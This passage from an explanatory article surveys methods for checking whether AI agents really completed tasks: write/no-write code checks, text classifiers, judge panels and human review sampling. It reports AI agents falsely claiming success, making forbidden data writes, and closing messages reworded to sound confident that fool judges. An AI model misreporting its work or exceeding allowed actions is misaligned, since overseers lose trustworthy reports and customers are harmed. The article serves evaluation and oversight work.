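The agreement is also less remarkable than it looks, because the experts passed 87% of the runs and a program that passed every run would have agreed with them that often. All 55 runs that the experts failed were caught, but with so few failures, the true false-pass rate could still be as high as about 6%.

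In the audit, the other benchmarks' verdicts matched the experts' on 69% to 90% of runs. But Vaghasiya and colleagues tested Tool-Veritas on their own tasks and mostly with different agents, so the comparison isn't controlled. They present the result as evidence for the design, not as a ranking of benchmarks.

Even 19 false fails affect the ranking of agents. The experts passed GLM-5, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-4o-mini equally often, but Tool-Veritas passed GPT-4o-mini on four fewer tasks than GLM-5. If the judge can't override a rule, a person therefore needs a way to correct a faulty condition.

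### Was a write expected, and did one occur?

Im's program is a much simpler check that needs no target state. For each run, it compares whether the task calls for a change to the data with whether a write call succeeded.

| | A write succeeded | No write succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The task calls for a write | correct action | missed action |
| The task calls for no write | premature commitment | correct refusal |

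The program passes correct actions and correct refusals and fails the rest. It failed all 11 runs with forbidden writes in Im's labelled sample, most of which the older judges had passed. That result was partly guaranteed, because Im counted a run among the 11 only if a write had succeeded where the benchmark expected none, which the program also checks for.

In 53 of the 120 labelled runs, the annotators judged the agent's decision to change or not change the data to be wrong. The program caught 24 of these: the 11 forbidden writes and 13 runs that lacked a necessary write. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was supposed to write and did, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. For example, the program would label an exchange for size M "correct action" even if M was the wrong size.

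GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in the study, caught 34 of the 53 without seeing the company's policy. But it marked 11 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct as failures, while the program marked only 2. The judge and the program did not differ significantly in overall agreement with the annotators, but this sample doesn't show that they are equally good. Im suggests running both, but didn't test a rule for combining them.

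The benchmark specifies which tasks call for a write. For a live service, Im proposes defining this for each type of request. That works for a question about opening hours, but an exchange request calls for a write only if the shirt is in stock and the shop's policy allows the exchange. The shop's program would have to look up these conditions in the records for each request. If the policy leaves room for discretion, the judge or a person has to decide whether to expect a write.

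How much the check helps also depends on the domain. Without extra safeguards, the agents made forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline runs but only 0.8% of retail runs. Im tentatively attributes the difference to the airline tasks, many of which encourage the agent to break a rule.

Im also recommends recomputing the four labels whenever the agent's software changes and having people review only the runs whose label changed. Recomputing the labels needs no model calls. But if an update makes the agent choose size M instead of S, the label stays the same, so the shop should compare the changed fields as well.

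### Detectors that choose runs for review

Advani trained small text classifiers to recognise false successes. The main one counts the words and two-word phrases in a run, gives more weight to those that are rare across runs, and feeds the weighted counts to a set of decision trees. It takes about a millisecond per run. In the table, each method flags the most suspicious 5%, 10% or 20% of the tau2-bench runs it was given.

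| Share of runs flagged | False successes found by the detector | Correct flags by the detector | False successes found by the best judge | Correct flags by the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

The often-quoted comparison of 72% with 13% isn't like for like, because the published rates imply that about 7% of the detector's runs were false successes, against about 45% of the judge's. Adjusting the judge's figures to the detector's mix of runs suggests that the judge would find about 16% of false successes and that only about one in nine of its flags would be correct, so the detector still does better.

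But it may do worse on tasks it hasn't seen. Its AUROC was 0.94 when Advani split the runs at random and 0.83 when no task appeared in both training and test data. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.94 matches finding 72% at a 10% flag rate, and 0.83 would mean finding about 45%.

The detector performs even worse in a new domain. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC was at most 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class raised a simpler classifier's AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83.

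A second detector, which reads only the sequence of calls, reached an AUROC of 0.95 on AppWorld at separating agents that falsely reported success from agents that admitted failure. A service can already tell these apart by the status the agent reports. The result doesn't show that the sequence of calls distinguishes failed runs from completed ones.

These detectors are suited to choosing which runs to review more closely. Suppose the shop's agent reports success in 1,000 conversations, and 70 of those reports are false. At the published rates, the detector would flag 100 conversations, catching 50 of the false reports and missing 20. Reviewing the flagged conversations would take about 18 hours, roughly a tenth of the time needed to review all 1,000.

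Using the same flags as the final verdict would fail 50 completed runs. The detector also can't explain a flag, because it has only learned which words tend to accompany failure and never looks up order 4420. Closing messages reworded to sound confident misled it about as often as they misled the judges. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) adds that a run with an omitted step looks much like ordinary text and tool use, which makes omissions hard to detect by looking for unusual patterns.

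### Repeated votes and panels

Another way to back up a judge is to run it several times or use several judges. The effect depends on how you combine the votes. The table assumes independent votes from the judge described earlier, which passes 90% of completed runs and fails 70% of failed ones.

| Rule | Completed runs passed | Failed runs failed |
|---|---|---|
| one vote | 90% | 70% |
| majority of three | 97% | 78% |
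| fail only if all three votes say fail | 99.9% | 34% |
| pass only if all three votes say pass | 73% | 97% |

If the three votes are always the same, every row equals the first. Real judges fall somewhere in between. In Mohammadi's refund tests, a single vote caught 86% of the planted errors. A majority of three votes by the same judge caught 84% and took three times as many judge calls.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

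effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together. The panel was 72.0% accurate, and the best single judge was 71.8% accurate.

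People also disagree about many of these sentences, so the figures may not carry over to agent runs. But Ghafouri found a similar pattern with medical agents. The best single judge had a paired discrimination of 81 points, and combining all six judges raised it only to about 85 because their errors largely overlapped. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the prompt style didn't remove the shared errors.

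A unanimous panel can still be useful when false alarms are the main problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the evaluators at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils. Each evaluator looks for one fault in a reply, such as excessive praise or a factual error. A second model had failed to confirm 94% of 140,000 reported faults, and analysts were losing time on these reports.

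The company now runs most evaluators up to five times and reports a fault only if every run finds it. It stops at the first run that finds none, so a good reply usually needs only one call. The company also chose a judge model for each evaluator and rewrote the criteria to cover only clear faults. On 2,482 test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. The evaluators still caught all 570 severe faults in a separate test set.

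Most of this improvement probably came from the new criteria. On three evaluators, requiring three unanimous votes instead of one reduced the flags by about 40%, and five of the 21 evaluators use only one vote. The severe faults were also designed to be obvious, so they don't show what happens to subtler ones.

The study concerns the quality of replies, not whether an agent completed a task. MagicSchool has separate safeguards that act in real time, and a missed borderline reply does little harm. In the shop, a missed failure leaves a customer waiting for a shirt that never arrives. False successes also look convincing, so at least one of several votes will often be a pass. If the shop uses a panel, it should treat a split vote as UNSURE and send the run to a person.

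### What people should review

People should review every run that the first three steps leave in doubt. They should also review a sample of the runs that passed, because only this can reveal failures that both the code and the judge missed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends drawing this sample at random with known probabilities, because a judge's error rates can change from one agent to another.

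Say the shop has 1,000 conversations in a week, of which 900 pass and 40 remain in doubt. Reviewing those 40 and a random sample of 60 passes takes 18 hours. If 2 of the 60 are failures, the 900 passes probably contain about 30 failures, though the number could be anywhere from about 4 to 100. The range narrows as the weekly samples accumulate, as long as the agent and the judge stay the same.

The shop should also sample the failures, since all of Tool-Veritas's errors were among them. To find faulty code checks, it can have the judge assess some of the runs that the code rejected. If the judge marks the task as completed, the run still counts as a failure, but a person inspects the check. After correcting a check, the shop can apply it to all saved runs.

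A sudden change in the pass rate is another reason for human review. At MagicSchool, the pass rate for factual accuracy once fell from 97% to 11% in a day because the provider had upgraded the judge's model, not because the replies had become worse.

### When no code can read the result

Suppose the shop's agent also has to book a pickup on a courier's website. The shop can't query the courier's database, so the second step has nothing to compare, and the verdict depends on the judge. Running the judge five times wouldn't help if the last screenshot doesn't show the pickup date.

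*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that the evaluator should obtain any evidence missing from the record before deciding. For the pickup, the evaluator could open the booking page with read-only access or look for the courier's confirmation email. Once the evidence includes the date and address, a program may be able to compare them after all.

The agent can supply some of this evidence itself. In the robot study *RUIBench*, Claude Code made 70% of its false claims of success without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92% of its false claims that way. Telling the agent about failed actions reduced false claims only somewhat. The shop could require the agent to reopen the booking after its last action, so that the record includes the courier's own page.

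Tool replies can partly substitute for a missing final state, as in Ghafouri's study, where the server acknowledged medical orders but never saved them.

If the courier sends no confirmation and the booking page is inaccessible, the honest verdict is UNSURE. An employee can then phone the courier.
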